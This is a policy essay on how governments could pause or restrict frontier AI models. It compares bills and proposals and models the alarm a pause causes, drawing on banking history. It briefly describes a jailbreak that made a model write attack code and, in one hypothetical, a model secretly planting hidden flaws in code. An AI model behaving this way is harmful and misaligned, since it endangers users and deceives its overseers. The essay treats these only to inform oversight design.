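Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* describes rules meant to avoid both outcomes. It is a fictional account of a company, Unicorn AI, operating under the advocacy group's proposals. A team of ten to twelve federal examiners works inside the company permanently, as Federal Reserve supervisors do at the largest banks. The examiners see internal test results and records of who raised which concerns, but they do not approve research or product decisions.

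A separate federal team evaluates each new Unicorn model twice, once before the company uses it internally and once before public release. Unicorn gives 45 days' notice of internal use. The evaluators then have 30 days with a version of the model that lacks its usual safeguards, so they can test what it can do, including tasks it would normally refuse. They can extend the review only for cause and in writing. If they find nothing, Unicorn may proceed. The rules do not cover training runs.

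In the story, the evaluators get further on hacking tasks than Unicorn's own testers did, far enough to cross a threshold in the company's published safety framework. The examiner in charge sends a findings letter, and Unicorn has seven days to respond with a repair plan. Internal use stops in the meantime, because Unicorn's framework requires safeguards at that threshold and the government holds the company to it. The dispute lasts a few weeks and never becomes public. A separate emergency order exists for imminent, severe harm, but the group expects that officials will almost never need it.

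This illustrates a routine restriction well, because a failed test delays the model without anyone declaring a crisis. It is less informative about conflict, because Unicorn gives in quickly. A real company might insist that the evaluators' method exaggerates the danger, and it is unclear from the story who would settle that dispute. A company could also write a lax framework and then comply with it, although the regulator would have to approve the framework and could raise the minimum standards later.

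A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled on 23 September would go further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require federal approval before any advanced model reached the public, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. It would also pause development of the most powerful systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, so slow hiring would prolong the pause. Executives who broke the bill's ban on superintelligence could face up to 20 years in prison.

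### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines regular inspections with an emergency power. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. The bill defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The inspections apply only to developers that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Emergency orders can apply to any frontier developer.

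Each of these very large developers would hire a private assessor licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. At least every six months, the assessor would report on whether the developer was controlling catastrophic risk well enough that its models' expected benefits outweighed that risk. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would correct any problems, and the assessor would have another seven days to judge the answer. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy.

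The assessor cannot hold a model back. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for hiring no assessor, denying access or failing to answer a report, but the bill sets no express fine for answering the report and then not making the recommended repair. The Under Secretary could address this in regulations, which must cover when corrective action is mandatory. Inspections also happen at set intervals rather than before each release, so a developer could put a new model on sale between two reports as long as it published its own risk assessment by the day of release.

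An assessor that concludes a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, so an order could pause training. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from one of several listed causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyber-attack without meaningful human oversight.

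Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, this bill lets the government act before anything has gone wrong. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". This is a weaker condition than "imminent" suggests, because a risk can be present today even if the harm is unlikely to occur for years.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary finds in writing that the danger leaves no time. The Secretary would have to state in the order what would end it and, if a repair would help, what the developer should do.

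Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence. If the developer asks on the last day, the decision could take until 10 April. The provisional order would expire on 15 April at the latest, 45 days after it began. Before then, the Secretary could replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, and renew that order for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding on the current facts. The developer can apply for an earlier release and must get an answer within 14 days.

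Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could review only a final order, unless the developer claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, which would go to committees of Congress within three days. A provisional order that lasted 18 days, as the June controls did, could therefore begin and end without a court ruling on the evidence or a published explanation, although the developer would have the reasons in writing.

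Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violation could bring ten years in prison. The bill does not require officials or developers to rehearse a shutdown.

### Rasser's ladder and an imagined jailbreak

Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants Congress to create an agency that reviews every frontier model for 30 days before release and can run an emergency review in 72 hours. The agency would match its response to the danger. For a narrow jailbreak, it would require a patch and monitoring. If the model gave moderate help to people misusing it, the agency could set conditions on the model's use, narrow access and require better logging. If users could get round the safeguards on a high-risk capability, the agency would impose restrictions until the developer fixed the safeguards. An acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency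 order and a classified review.

Suppose a popular model goes on sale in April, and in June researchers at a cloud company report that they can make it write attack code.

1. **Before release.** The agency spent 30 days reviewing the model in March, with outside evaluators, and wrote down its findings. It therefore has a record of how well the model could hack and how well the safeguards held.
2. **Monday, 9 a.m.** The researchers send their report to the agency. Officials ask whether it describes a credible and acute threat. If it doesn't, they can handle it as an ordinary repair.
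3. **Monday to Thursday.** Officials think the threat may be acute and begin the 72-hour review. They try to reproduce the jailbreak and compare the results with the March record. The model stays online.
4. **Thursday, 9 a.m.** Officials confirm that the jailbreak works, but only for simple attack code that other public models also write. They order a patch and extra monitoring. If the jailbreak had exposed the model's full hacking ability, they could have limited that capability to approved users.
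5. **The next 30 days.** Independent evaluators check the finding, and the agency issues a written determination. If it misses the deadline, the order lapses. The developer can also go to court.

Developers take months over this kind of review, but Rasser argues that the agency could do it in three days because it would be checking one specific claim against results it already had. He notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which he would make the agency's technical core, has already done more than 40 evaluations. But it has only about 30 staff, and two urgent reports in the same week might overwhelm it. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year, compared with the roughly $30 million in total that it has received since 2024.

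Amazon reported the Fable 5 jailbreak on a Thursday evening, so a 72-hour review would have ended on Sunday evening. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could find the same flaws, the review would probably have led to a patch. If officials were right that the jailbreak gave the public Mythos-level hacking, the agency could have restricted that capability, but it would have remained available over the weekend.

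The ladder might not have shortened the restriction. A temporary order could run for 30 days before the agency had to justify it fully, which is longer than the June controls lasted. A milder order also does not always have milder effects, as Anthropic's worldwide shutdown showed. An agency choosing "narrower access" would first have to find out whether the developer could distinguish permitted users from others.

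Rasser's main argument for accepting a review of every model is that companies can plan for a known delay, whereas the cost of an unexpected shutdown has no clear upper limit. He expects much of the 30 days to overlap with testing that developers already do. He also compares the review to FedRAMP, the American programme that certifies cloud services for government use, and argues that foreign buyers might come to prefer models that had passed. That is plausible if buyers trust the review, but earning their trust would take some years of consistent decisions.

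### The designs side by side

Neither House bill is likely to become law soon. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the House had only the week of 14 September to act before breaking until after the midterm elections. Speaker Mike Johnson had said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Lieu had called in August for his bill to pass this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Scripps News reported that the Sanders–Casar bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. The plans from OpenAI, Anthropic, Rasser and Americans for Responsible Innovation have no legal force.

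In the table, "prepared" means officials or companies would hold the power in reserve. A dash means the point is open or unreported.

| Design | Trigger | Who decides | What they can order | How long | How to challenge it | Drills | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (prepared) | Listed incident outside testing | Homeland Security Secretary | Restrict, suspend or shut down | No limit | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | None | $20 million a day |
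| AI Emergency Button Act (prepared) | – | Developer | Shutdown of its own model | – | – | – | – |
| UK amendment (prepared) | Emergency with catastrophic risk | Secretary of State | Shut down data centres or AI systems | – | – | Compulsory | – |
| EU AI Act, Articles 92 and 93 (prepared) | Non-compliance or systemic risk | European Commission | Reduce risk, restrict, withdraw or recall | No limit | EU courts | None | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
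| California's plan (prepared) | Grave danger the company does not contain | State authorities | Shutdown, including of training | – | – | Periodic tests | – |
| China proposal (prepared) | AI emergency | – | Graded safety measures | – | – | – | – |
| Executive order of 2 June (routine review) | New model, if the developer agrees | Developer | Nothing | Up to 30 days' early access | – | None | None |
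| OpenAI's plan (routine review) | New model | Developer, after federal evaluation | Nothing | Until the evaluator's deadline | – | – | Liability for severe harm |
| Anthropic's plan (routine power) | Failed government test | Government | Block or reverse deployment | – | – | – | – |
| Sanders–Casar bill (routine power) | Any advanced release | Federal government | Refuse release | Until approval | – | – | 20 years in prison for breaking the superintelligence ban |
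| Americans for Responsible Innovation (mixed) | New model; imminent, severe harm | Federal evaluators and regulator | Hold until repaired; emergency order | 30-day review | Seven days to reply | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act (mixed) | Six-monthly report; imminent catastrophic risk | Private assessor; Commerce Secretary | Assessor only recommends; Secretary can suspend or restrict | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Hearing; court after a final order | None | $10 million a day; ten years in prison |
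| Rasser's ladder (mixed) | New model; credible, acute threat | New federal agency | Anything from a patch to an emergency order | 30-day review; emergency order lapses without a timely determination | Courts | – | – |

Routine inspection is much more common in these plans than a routine power to stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would get a report every six months, but a compulsory halt would require the Commerce Secretary to declare an imminent catastrophic risk. Under OpenAI's plan, the evaluator could not order a halt. Only the Sanders–Casar bill and the proposals from Anthropic, Rasser and Americans for Responsible Innovation would allow a model to be held back as a result of a routine review.

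## What an intervention tells those who observe it

Officials would rarely stop a model under most of these plans, so a customer who learned of a stop would reasonably wonder what the officials had found. How much the customer should infer depends on how often officials stop dangerous models and how often they stop safe ones.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that developers release 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous, and outsiders cannot tell which. An observer who knows nothing else should put the chance that a given model is dangerous at 5 per cent.

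Now suppose officials have private evidence and pause only the models that worry them. They pause 80 per cent of the dangerous models (40) and 2 per cent of the safe ones (19). The observer's estimate of the chance that a paused model is dangerous therefore rises to 40 in 59, or 68 per cent. The table compares this policy with pausing every release and with using a published test that stops 80 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of safe ones.

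| | Pauses on private evidence | A pause for every release | A published test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models paused, of 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Safe models paused, of 950 | 19 | 950 | 190 |
| Chance that a paused model is dangerous | 40 ÷ 59 = 68% | 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5% | 40 ÷ 230 = 17% |
| Chance that an unpaused model is dangerous | 10 ÷ 941 = 1.1% | No such models | 10 ÷ 770 = 1.3% |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answers. The observer starts with odds of 1 to 19 that the model is dangerous and multiplies them by the share of dangerous models that officials pause, divided by the share of safe models that they pause. With private evidence the multiplier is 80 ÷ 2, or 40, which gives odds of 40 to 19. The multiplier is 4 with the published test and 1 when officials pause everything.

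Publishing a test does not in itself make a stop less alarming. If the published test were as accurate as the private evidence, failing it would also raise the estimate to 68 per cent. Failing it raises the estimate to only 17 per cent because the test stops ten times as many safe models, which burdens their developers.

Publication lets observers work out the multiplier. They could not do this after the June order against Anthropic, because Lutnick's letter gave no standard. Suppose one observer thought officials had acted on good evidence, and another thought they stopped one model in ten for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a quarrel with the company. The first would move to 68 per cent and the second would stay at 5 per cent. Someone who found both explanations equally likely would move to about 28 per cent.

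Observers also learn something when officials do not pause a model. If officials act on private evidence, the estimated chance that an unpaused model is dangerous falls from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. This is reassuring, although 10 of the 50 dangerous models were not paused. When officials pause every release, the end of a pause is reassuring only if someone examined the model during the pause and could have blocked its release.

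The example assumes that everyone knows how common dangerous models are. If observers initially put the chance that a model is dangerous at 1 per cent, a pause based on private evidence raises their estimate to 29 per cent. If they start at 20 per cent, it rises to 91 per cent. The same order would therefore alarm people much more if they were already nervous. It might also change what they think of similar models from other developers, an effect these calculations do not include.

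### Extensions of a routine pause

Suppose officials pause every release for 30 days and examine the model during that time. Because the pause applies to every model, observers learn nothing from it about whether a particular model is dangerous. On day 30, officials extend the pause for 80 per cent of dangerous models and 2 per cent of safe ones. These are the same proportions as in the private-evidence case, so an extension raises observers' estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous to 68 per cent.

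The 30 days are still useful, because officials can investigate without anyone drawing conclusions. But on day 30 they must decide whether to extend the pause, and an extension could cause the alarm that a universal pause seemed to avoid. A law that sets detailed rules for the first 30 days but leaves extensions to discretion would regulate only the part of the process from which observers learn nothing.

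Allowing extensions for reasons other than safety makes an extension a weaker sign of danger, but it also delays more safe models. Suppose the agency is short of staff and, in addition to its extensions on safety grounds, extends a random fifth of the reviews it would otherwise have finished on time. It would then extend the reviews of about 42 dangerous models and 205 safe ones, so an extension would raise observers' estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous to only 17 per cent. About 186 of the safe models would be delayed for reasons unrelated to them. If the agency had to publish its reason for each extension, observers could disregard those due to staffing, and an extension on safety grounds would again indicate a 68 per cent chance of danger.

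Requiring a written cause for each extension, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, protects developers from an idle agency but makes each extension more alarming if outsiders hear of it. A law could soften this effect by publishing a list of test results that many safe models also produce and giving any model with one of those results a standard second period of, say, 15 days. Observers would then pay most attention to what happened at the end of the second period. The review achieves nothing unless some decision eventually separates dangerous models from safe ones.

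The same applies to emergency orders. Investors would learn something if the Commerce Secretary renewed a 90-day order under the FRONTIER Act, and also if the order lapsed.

### Why alarm delays action

An official who expects a pause to cause alarm has a reason to wait for stronger evidence. Suppose that pausing a dangerous model avoids harm of 100, in any unit, and that every pause directly causes harm of 5. Ignoring alarm, the official should pause a model when the chance that it is dangerous is above 5 per cent, because the expected harm avoided is then more than 5. If alarm adds harm of 10 to each pause, the official acts only above 15 per cent. A model with a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous then stays on the market, even though pausing it would avoid expected harm of 10, twice the direct harm of the pause.

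If officials wait for stronger evidence before pausing models, each later pause will alarm observers more, because they know officials now require that evidence. To see how large this effect could be, suppose officials assess 100 models as follows.

| Officials' estimate of danger | Number of models | Dangerous models expected among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 0.8 |
| 10% | 12 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 6 | 1.2 |
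| 90% | 2 | 1.8 |

Officials who pause every model with more than a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous pause 20 models, of which 4.2 are dangerous on average. Observers therefore put the chance that a paused model is dangerous at 21 per cent. Suppose that this estimate produces the alarm cost of 10, and that the alarm cost rises in proportion to the estimate.

1. Taking the alarm cost into account, officials raise their threshold to 15 per cent and stop pausing the models in the 10 per cent group.
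2. They now pause 8 models, of which 3 are dangerous on average. Observers' estimate for a paused model rises to 37.5 per cent and the alarm cost to about 18, which pushes the threshold up to 23 per cent.
3. Officials therefore stop pausing the 20 per cent group too. A pause now implies a 90 per cent chance of danger, the alarm cost is about 43, and the threshold is 48 per cent.

The process ends there, because the last two models are still worth pausing. Officials now catch 1.8 of the 5 dangerous models on average, down from 4.2 at the start.

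Officials in this example would do better to bind themselves to the 5 per cent threshold. The gain, which is the harm avoided minus the direct and alarm costs, is 120 under the fixed rule and about 84 when they decide case by case. But for each model in the 10 per cent group, officials would gain by breaking the rule if nobody noticed. The result depends on alarm growing with the observers' estimate. If the alarm cost stayed at 10 whatever people inferred, the threshold would stop at 15 per cent.

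Bankers showed a similar reluctance before the financial crisis of 2008 reached its peak. According to a Brookings account (2018), Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson privately urged large financial institutions to raise more capital, and most resisted. They feared looking vulnerable because they had seen executives lose their jobs at banks that did raise money. But they also thought they were diversified enough and did not want to dilute their shareholders' stakes, so it is hard to say how much the fear of looking vulnerable contributed.

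### When observers react to one another

So far each observer has judged the danger alone. In a currency crisis or a bank run, people also care about what others will do. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) models how a policy choice affects people in that situation. Its main example is a central bank defending a fixed exchange rate against many small speculators.

The bank knows its own strength, a number that the speculators can only estimate. The exchange rate holds unless the share of speculators who attack exceeds this number. Attacking costs each speculator an amount *r* and pays 1 if the rate collapses. The bank can raise *r*, for instance by increasing interest rates, but this is also costly for the bank.

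If the bank has to fix *r* before it learns its own strength, observers learn nothing about that strength from the choice, and the model has one outcome. The exchange rate collapses when the bank's strength is below 1 − *r*. With *r* at 0.3, it collapses for every bank weaker than 0.7. Raising *r* to 0.5 would save the banks between 0.5 and 0.7.

The outcome is no longer unique if the bank chooses *r* after learning its strength. A very weak bank will not raise *r*, because the defence would harm it more than keeping the exchange rate would benefit it, and a very strong bank does not need to. Speculators who see *r* go up can conclude that the bank's strength is somewhere in between, but they can react to this in different ways.

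Speculators may all ignore the increase, in which case the bank has no reason to make it, and every bank with a strength below 0.7 still loses its exchange rate. Or they may all decide not to attack once *r* reaches a certain level. If reaching that level costs the bank 0.2, only banks weaker than 0.2 lose their exchange rate. A bank with a strength of 0.5 would fail in the first case and survive in the second, purely because of what speculators expected of each other. The paper calls this a policy trap. Angeletos and colleagues found that it persists when speculators see the policy imperfectly, and even when the bank's measure only wastes money and has no direct effect on an attacker's costs.

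Several features of the model fit AI reasonably well. Officials who have tested an AI system know things that outsiders do not, and outsiders usually hear about a pause. The idea that officials act only in middling cases also partly carries over, because they have no reason to pause a harmless system and little reason to pause one whose weights are already widely available online. Observers might therefore infer from a pause that the danger is serious and that officials think they can still contain it.

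The crowd in the model resembles a developer's customers and investors. A business customer may leave because it expects that others will leave and that the developer will then run short of money for support. But the result requires many small players, and some developers have very large backers, such as Anthropic's backer Amazon. When Angeletos and colleagues replace the crowd with a single large speculator, the multiple outcomes disappear as that speculator's information becomes precise.

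The banking model fits AI worst in its account of the danger. A sound bank can fail because people believe it will, but an AI system's ability to help someone build a weapon does not depend on how many people fear it. The officials' aims also differ, since the central bank in the model wants to calm the public and the Commerce Department in June was not trying to protect confidence in Anthropic.

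The most useful result for designing pauses is that a policy fixed before the official learns anything reveals nothing. Pausing every release for 30 days meets this condition, as do a stock exchange's circuit breakers, which halt trading after a set fall in prices. A threshold rule meets it only in part, because when a model crosses the threshold, observers learn the test result, though nothing about the officials' private views.

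### Borrowing from the Federal Reserve

Governments have intervened against frontier models too rarely to test these ideas on AI, but banking offers much better data. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, lends to sound banks through its discount window. Banks have long avoided borrowing there for fear that others will take it as a sign of weakness, a reluctance economists call stigma.

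In December 2007 the Federal Reserve introduced a second way to borrow, the Term Auction Facility. The same banks could borrow from it or from the discount window against the same collateral, which allowed Armantier, Ghysels and colleagues (2011) to measure the stigma in *Discount Window Stigma during the 2007-2008 Financial Crisis*. Each auction winner paid the lowest accepted bid. A bank that bid below the window's rate and lost could still borrow from the window when the auction money was due. Without stigma, a bank would have had no good reason to bid above the window's rate.

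Over 21 auctions with 185 participating banks, 56 per cent of bids were above the window's rate. Mistakes are an unlikely explanation, because half of the banks that ever bid above that rate did so in at least two-thirds of the auctions they entered. These banks offered an average of 0.44 percentage points more than the window charged, which rose to 1.43 points after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. The actual extra cost averaged $172 million per auction, or about 7.5 per cent of the interest that banks paid.

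Some details support the signalling explanation. The Federal Reserve published weekly totals for each of its twelve districts, which made a borrower easier to identify in a small district than in New York. Banks outside New York were more likely to bid above the window's rate. Stigma was also more common when markets were under stress, as one would expect if nervous observers read more into the same signal.

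The Federal Reserve designed the auctions to make borrowing look less urgent. Banks bid together on a fixed date and waited three days for the money. No bank could take more than a tenth of the total, so a fully subscribed auction had at least ten winners, and the Federal Reserve did not name them at the time. Banks used the auctions heavily from the start, in sharp contrast to the discount window, though Armantier and colleagues could not rule out that some stigma remained.

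An AI agency could copy part of this by reviewing several developers' models together on fixed dates and keeping the reviews confidential until they were finished. That might work for unannounced models, but it could not work for a released model, because users would notice at once when it stopped answering. Banks also choose to borrow, whereas an official imposes a pause, so a bank is more like a developer deciding whether to report a dangerous test result. If reporting leads to a conspicuous stop, the developer may delay reporting, as the banks delayed borrowing.

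The later history of the discount window gives less reason to hope that routine use removes alarm. *Discount Window Stigma After the Global Financial Crisis* (Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar, 2024) examined individual overnight loans between banks from 2014 to 2024. It counted a loan as evidence of stigma if the borrower paid more than the window's rate.

In March 2020 the Federal Reserve cut the rate at its discount window and stopped reporting the window's lending totals by district. The eight largest American banks then announced that they had borrowed from the window, saying they wanted to break the stigma of doing so. Three days later, domestic banks took 83 per cent of their overnight loans at rates above the window's. These premiums faded over the following months, but that may be because markets calmed.

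Stigma returned in mid-2022, even though far more banks were using the window than before the pandemic. In the year after the banking turmoil of spring 2023, small domestic banks still paid a premium on more than half of their overnight borrowing, which cost them nearly $500 million. The earlier study also found no sign that banks became less reluctant after more of their peers borrowed. Banks that had themselves borrowed in the previous week showed less stigma, but they may have been less worried to begin with.

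The banks' fear may have been inaccurate. About 0.7 per cent of the banks in the later study failed during the decade, compared with 0.4 per cent of those that borrowed from the window. Armantier and colleagues point out that this contradicts the usual signalling theory, in which borrowers really are weaker. However, the loans may have kept some weak banks from failing, so the comparison does not prove that borrowers were as sound as other banks when they applied.

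The team suggests that habit plays a large part. Until 2003, a bank had to show that it had exhausted its private sources of funding before it could borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window, so borrowing implied trouble. The Federal Reserve dropped the requirement, but bankers had learned to avoid the window whenever they could, and many still do. The first pauses of AI models might shape expectations in a similar way. If people come to know pauses as emergencies, their reactions could take many years to change, even after a statute makes pauses routine.

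### Capital for nine banks at once

In October 2008 the US government gave capital to weak and strong banks together so that observers could not tell them apart. The money came from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), a rescue fund of up to $700 billion. SIGTARP's *Emergency Capital Injections Provided to Support the Viability of Bank of America* (2009), an audit by the fund's special inspector general, reports that nine institutions received $125 billion. Together they held about three-quarters of the assets of American-owned banks.

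Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke told the auditors that the nine banks differed in strength. He said officials had chosen them as a group to avoid marking any one bank as weak and starting a panic, according to a passage quoted in POGO's *Note to Treasury, Fed*. The plan would have failed if the strongest banks had declined the money. Paulson's talking points for his meeting with the chief executives included a warning that regulators would force any bank that refused the money to take it, as International Business Times reported in *Paulson in 2008 told bank CEOs they would be forced to* (2009).

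The uniform treatment did not last. Three months later Bank of America needed another $20 billion and a guarantee on about $118 billion of assets. The guarantee was announced but never completed. Citigroup also received another $20 billion. Later applicants to the programme went through a formal review that the first nine had skipped.

Repayment then became the signal of a bank's health. PBS (2009) reported that when Morgan Stanley returned its $10 billion in June 2009, it presented the repayment as evidence of its "strong capital position". Gooijers's master's thesis, *TARP Repayments and the Division of the Banking Industry*, studied the share prices of 256 banks and found that the market took repayment as a sign of better financial health.

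Large banks therefore pressed to leave TARP early. In November 2009 regulators told the remaining large banks that they could repay if they issued $1 of new shares for every $2 they repaid. Some asked to leave immediately, according to SIGTARP's *Exiting TARP* (2011). Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Citigroup all repaid that December, but only Citigroup met the one-for-two condition, as HousingWire's *Inspector general regulators let banks exit TARP too early* reported. The banks also wanted to escape limits on executive pay, but SIGTARP's *The Legacy of TARP's Bank Bailout Known as the Capital Purchase Program* (2015) attributes the government's leniency to pressure from banks trying to avoid the stigma of staying.

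If a government paused every leading developer's newest model during a scare, people would probably watch to see which one came back first. Developers would press for an early return, and officials might relax their checks, as the bank regulators did. Pausing every developer's model would also be harder to justify than the capital injections, because capital strengthens a weak bank and so protects the banks that lend to it, while pausing a safe model does nothing to repair a dangerous one.

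### When people need the alarm

Alarm can also be useful, although these arguments are mainly about its harms. Suppose a company uses a model to manage its computer network, and officials pause the model because it has been planting hidden flaws in code. An alarmed company would disconnect the model, search its recent code and warn its own customers. Other developers would check their models for the same behaviour. If the company assumed the pause was a routine delay, it might leave the flaws in place.

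Adding this benefit to the earlier sums lowers the threshold for a pause, so officials who count only the disruption from alarm will act too late. Suppose the alarm prevents further harm of 40 if the model is dangerous. A pause is then worthwhile when 140*p* is more than 15, so the threshold falls from 15 per cent to about 11. If the alarm prevents further harm of 200, the threshold returns to 5 per cent.

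The nine-bank plan also shows that deliberately hiding differences can do harm. Officials announced the programme as one for healthy banks although, according to SIGTARP, they had serious concerns about some of the nine. The auditors accepted that the emergency was real but told officials to describe their programmes more carefully. IBJ (2009) reported the auditors' conclusion that calling the banks healthy had damaged the rescue's credibility. If an AI agency described a pause as routine while privately believing that the model was dangerous, it would run the same risk, and people would have less reason to believe its next reassurance.

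Blurring the signal can also lead people to watch the wrong thing. Armantier and colleagues found that, of the 22 banks that suffered runs in March 2023, nine had paid more for overnight loans in the previous 90 days than the discount window charged, while only one had borrowed from the window. Paying more to avoid the window was a much better sign of trouble than borrowing from it, though borrowing was what bankers feared others would notice.

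A defender of routine pauses could reply that a sudden pause is a poor warning. Even if it raises a hospital's estimate of the chance of danger to 68 per cent, the hospital still doesn't know which functions are unsafe or what to check. The agency could pause every model on the same schedule and issue a specific warning whenever it found a problem.

This would be better for the hospital, but it brings back the problem of alarm, because officials would hesitate over whether to issue the warning. Requiring the agency to publish a result for every model on a fixed date would remove that choice. The agency could publish a grade and the affected functions while withholding details that would help attackers. A bad grade would still cause alarm, but officials could not delay it to keep people calm.

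Published grades could also reassure people too much. In the first example, 10 of the 770 models that pass the test are dangerous. A company that treated a pass as proof of safety might drop checks it would have kept if officials had paused every model without grading any. With sudden orders, the risk is instead that people start to ignore them after repeated false alarms.

A warning is much more useful once a model is in use. Before release, a model has few users to warn, so pausing every model for the same period withholds little information that people need. After release, customers may need to find flawed code or secure accounts, so a sudden order should probably alarm them if the danger is real. They also need to know what to look for. In June, Fable 5's customers got a warning but not that information.

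## Whether a promise to intervene will be kept

Officials who keep raising their threshold to avoid alarm catch fewer dangerous models than officials who stick to a fixed one. But a fixed threshold helps only if officials apply it when a pause would be unpopular, and if developers expect them to. The argument for committing in advance makes three claims:

1. A threat to pause a model changes what developers do only if they believe it.
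2. When the time comes, a pause is costly, and whoever has to order it is tempted to wait.
3. A rule fixed earlier takes that choice away.

### Why sensible decisions can make a bad policy

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The best policy to announce today may not be the one officials will want to carry out later. Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that the problem arises even when officials know the effects of their actions and share the public's goals.

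One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built there, but once houses exist, it is worth building dams to protect them. People who expect the dams will build houses, and the government will then build the dams. Announcing that there will be no dams does not help, because everyone knows the government will build them once families have moved in. A law against building houses on the plain would prevent families from moving there in the first place.

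The general argument needs only two periods. People make decisions *x*₁ and then *x*₂, the government sets policies *π*₁ and then *π*₂, and *S* measures how well society does. *X*₁ and *X*₂ describe how people's decisions respond to policy. In the second period *x*₁ has already happened, so officials who are free to choose set *π*₂ so that

(∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*X*₂/∂*π*₂) + ∂*S*/∂*π*₂ = 0.

But people chose *x*₁ partly on the basis of the *π*₂ they expected. The best plan takes this into account by adding another term to the left-hand side:

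(∂*X*₁/∂*π*₂)[∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*X*₂/∂*x*₁)].

This term is the effect of expected policy on what people do beforehand. It is zero only if people ignore future policy or their early decisions don't affect society.

A developer chooses its safeguards before officials decide whether to pause its model. Suppose safeguards for a new model would cost the developer 10, and that without them the model would do expected harm of 30. A pause would prevent the harm but cost society 40, of which 25 would fall on the developer. Once the unsafe model is in use, officials won't pause it, because the pause would cost more than the harm it prevents. The developer foresees this and doesn't spend the 10. If a rule forced officials to pause the unsafe model, the developer would spend 10 on safeguards to avoid losing 25. Society would then bear a cost of 10 instead of 30, and no pause would be needed.

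The officials in this example do consider the future. Kydland and Prescott point out that officials with discretion may weigh the whole future correctly and still do worse than if they followed a rule, because nothing makes their successors consider how expectations of later policy affect people now. For the problem to arise, developers need only some idea of how officials tend to decide.

### Prompt corrective action for banks

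Bank supervision is a good test of the argument, and Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* lists it among the leading examples of the problem. Closing a failing bank is unpopular, and a supervisor can always hope the bank will recover. In the 1980s, American supervisors let some insolvent banks stay open. Many people believed this had increased the eventual cost to the deposit insurance fund.

In *Bank Supervision* (1991), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed 72 banks that had trouble meeting minimum capital standards. Capital is what a bank's owners would have left after it paid its debts. GAO found that supervisors had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with banks. It concluded that they could and should have taken stronger action in 37 of the 72 cases, and it proposed tripwires that would force supervisors to act when they found specific unsafe practices.

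Congress passed a version of this, called prompt corrective action, in 1991. The law sorts banks into five categories by capital and requires harsher measures as capital falls. An undercapitalised bank must produce a plan to rebuild its capital. When a bank's capital falls to 2 per cent of its assets, supervisors must generally close it within 90 days. They can take another course only if the bank's main supervisor and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, agree and record their reasons.

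The rule had its first serious test in the financial crisis that began in 2007. *Did the Financial Reforms of the Early 1990s Fail?* (Balla, Prescott and Walter, 2015) compared small and mid-sized banks that failed in that crisis with those that failed between 1986 and 1992. In the quarter before it closed, the average failing bank had capital of about −1.5 per cent in the earlier period and about +1.5 per cent in the later one. By the law's measure, supervisors were therefore closing banks sooner.

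The insurance fund's losses nevertheless rose from about 14 per cent of failed banks' assets to about 24 per cent, and neither the banks' balance sheets nor local economic conditions explained the increase. The main weakness was the measure of capital. A failed bank's assets were typically worth only 75 to 85 per cent of the value in its accounts. Suppose a bank records assets of 100 and debts of 98. Its recorded capital is 2, so supervisors close it on time. If the assets are really worth 80, its debts still exceed its assets by 18.

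GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) reached a similar conclusion from 569 banks that fell below the capital thresholds between 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. Another 25 banks failed without first falling below a threshold. The median loss was 27.7 per cent of assets for failed banks that had fallen below a threshold and 29.1 per cent for the other 25. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO found no statistically significant difference in losses between the two groups.

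Supervisors usually knew about the trouble long before capital fell. More than 80 per cent of the banks that failed had been on a watch list, for over a year on average. In many cases supervisors took no enforcement action, or took it only days before the bank failed or crossed a capital threshold. The rule removed their discretion late in a bank's decline but left it in place earlier, when action would have been more useful.

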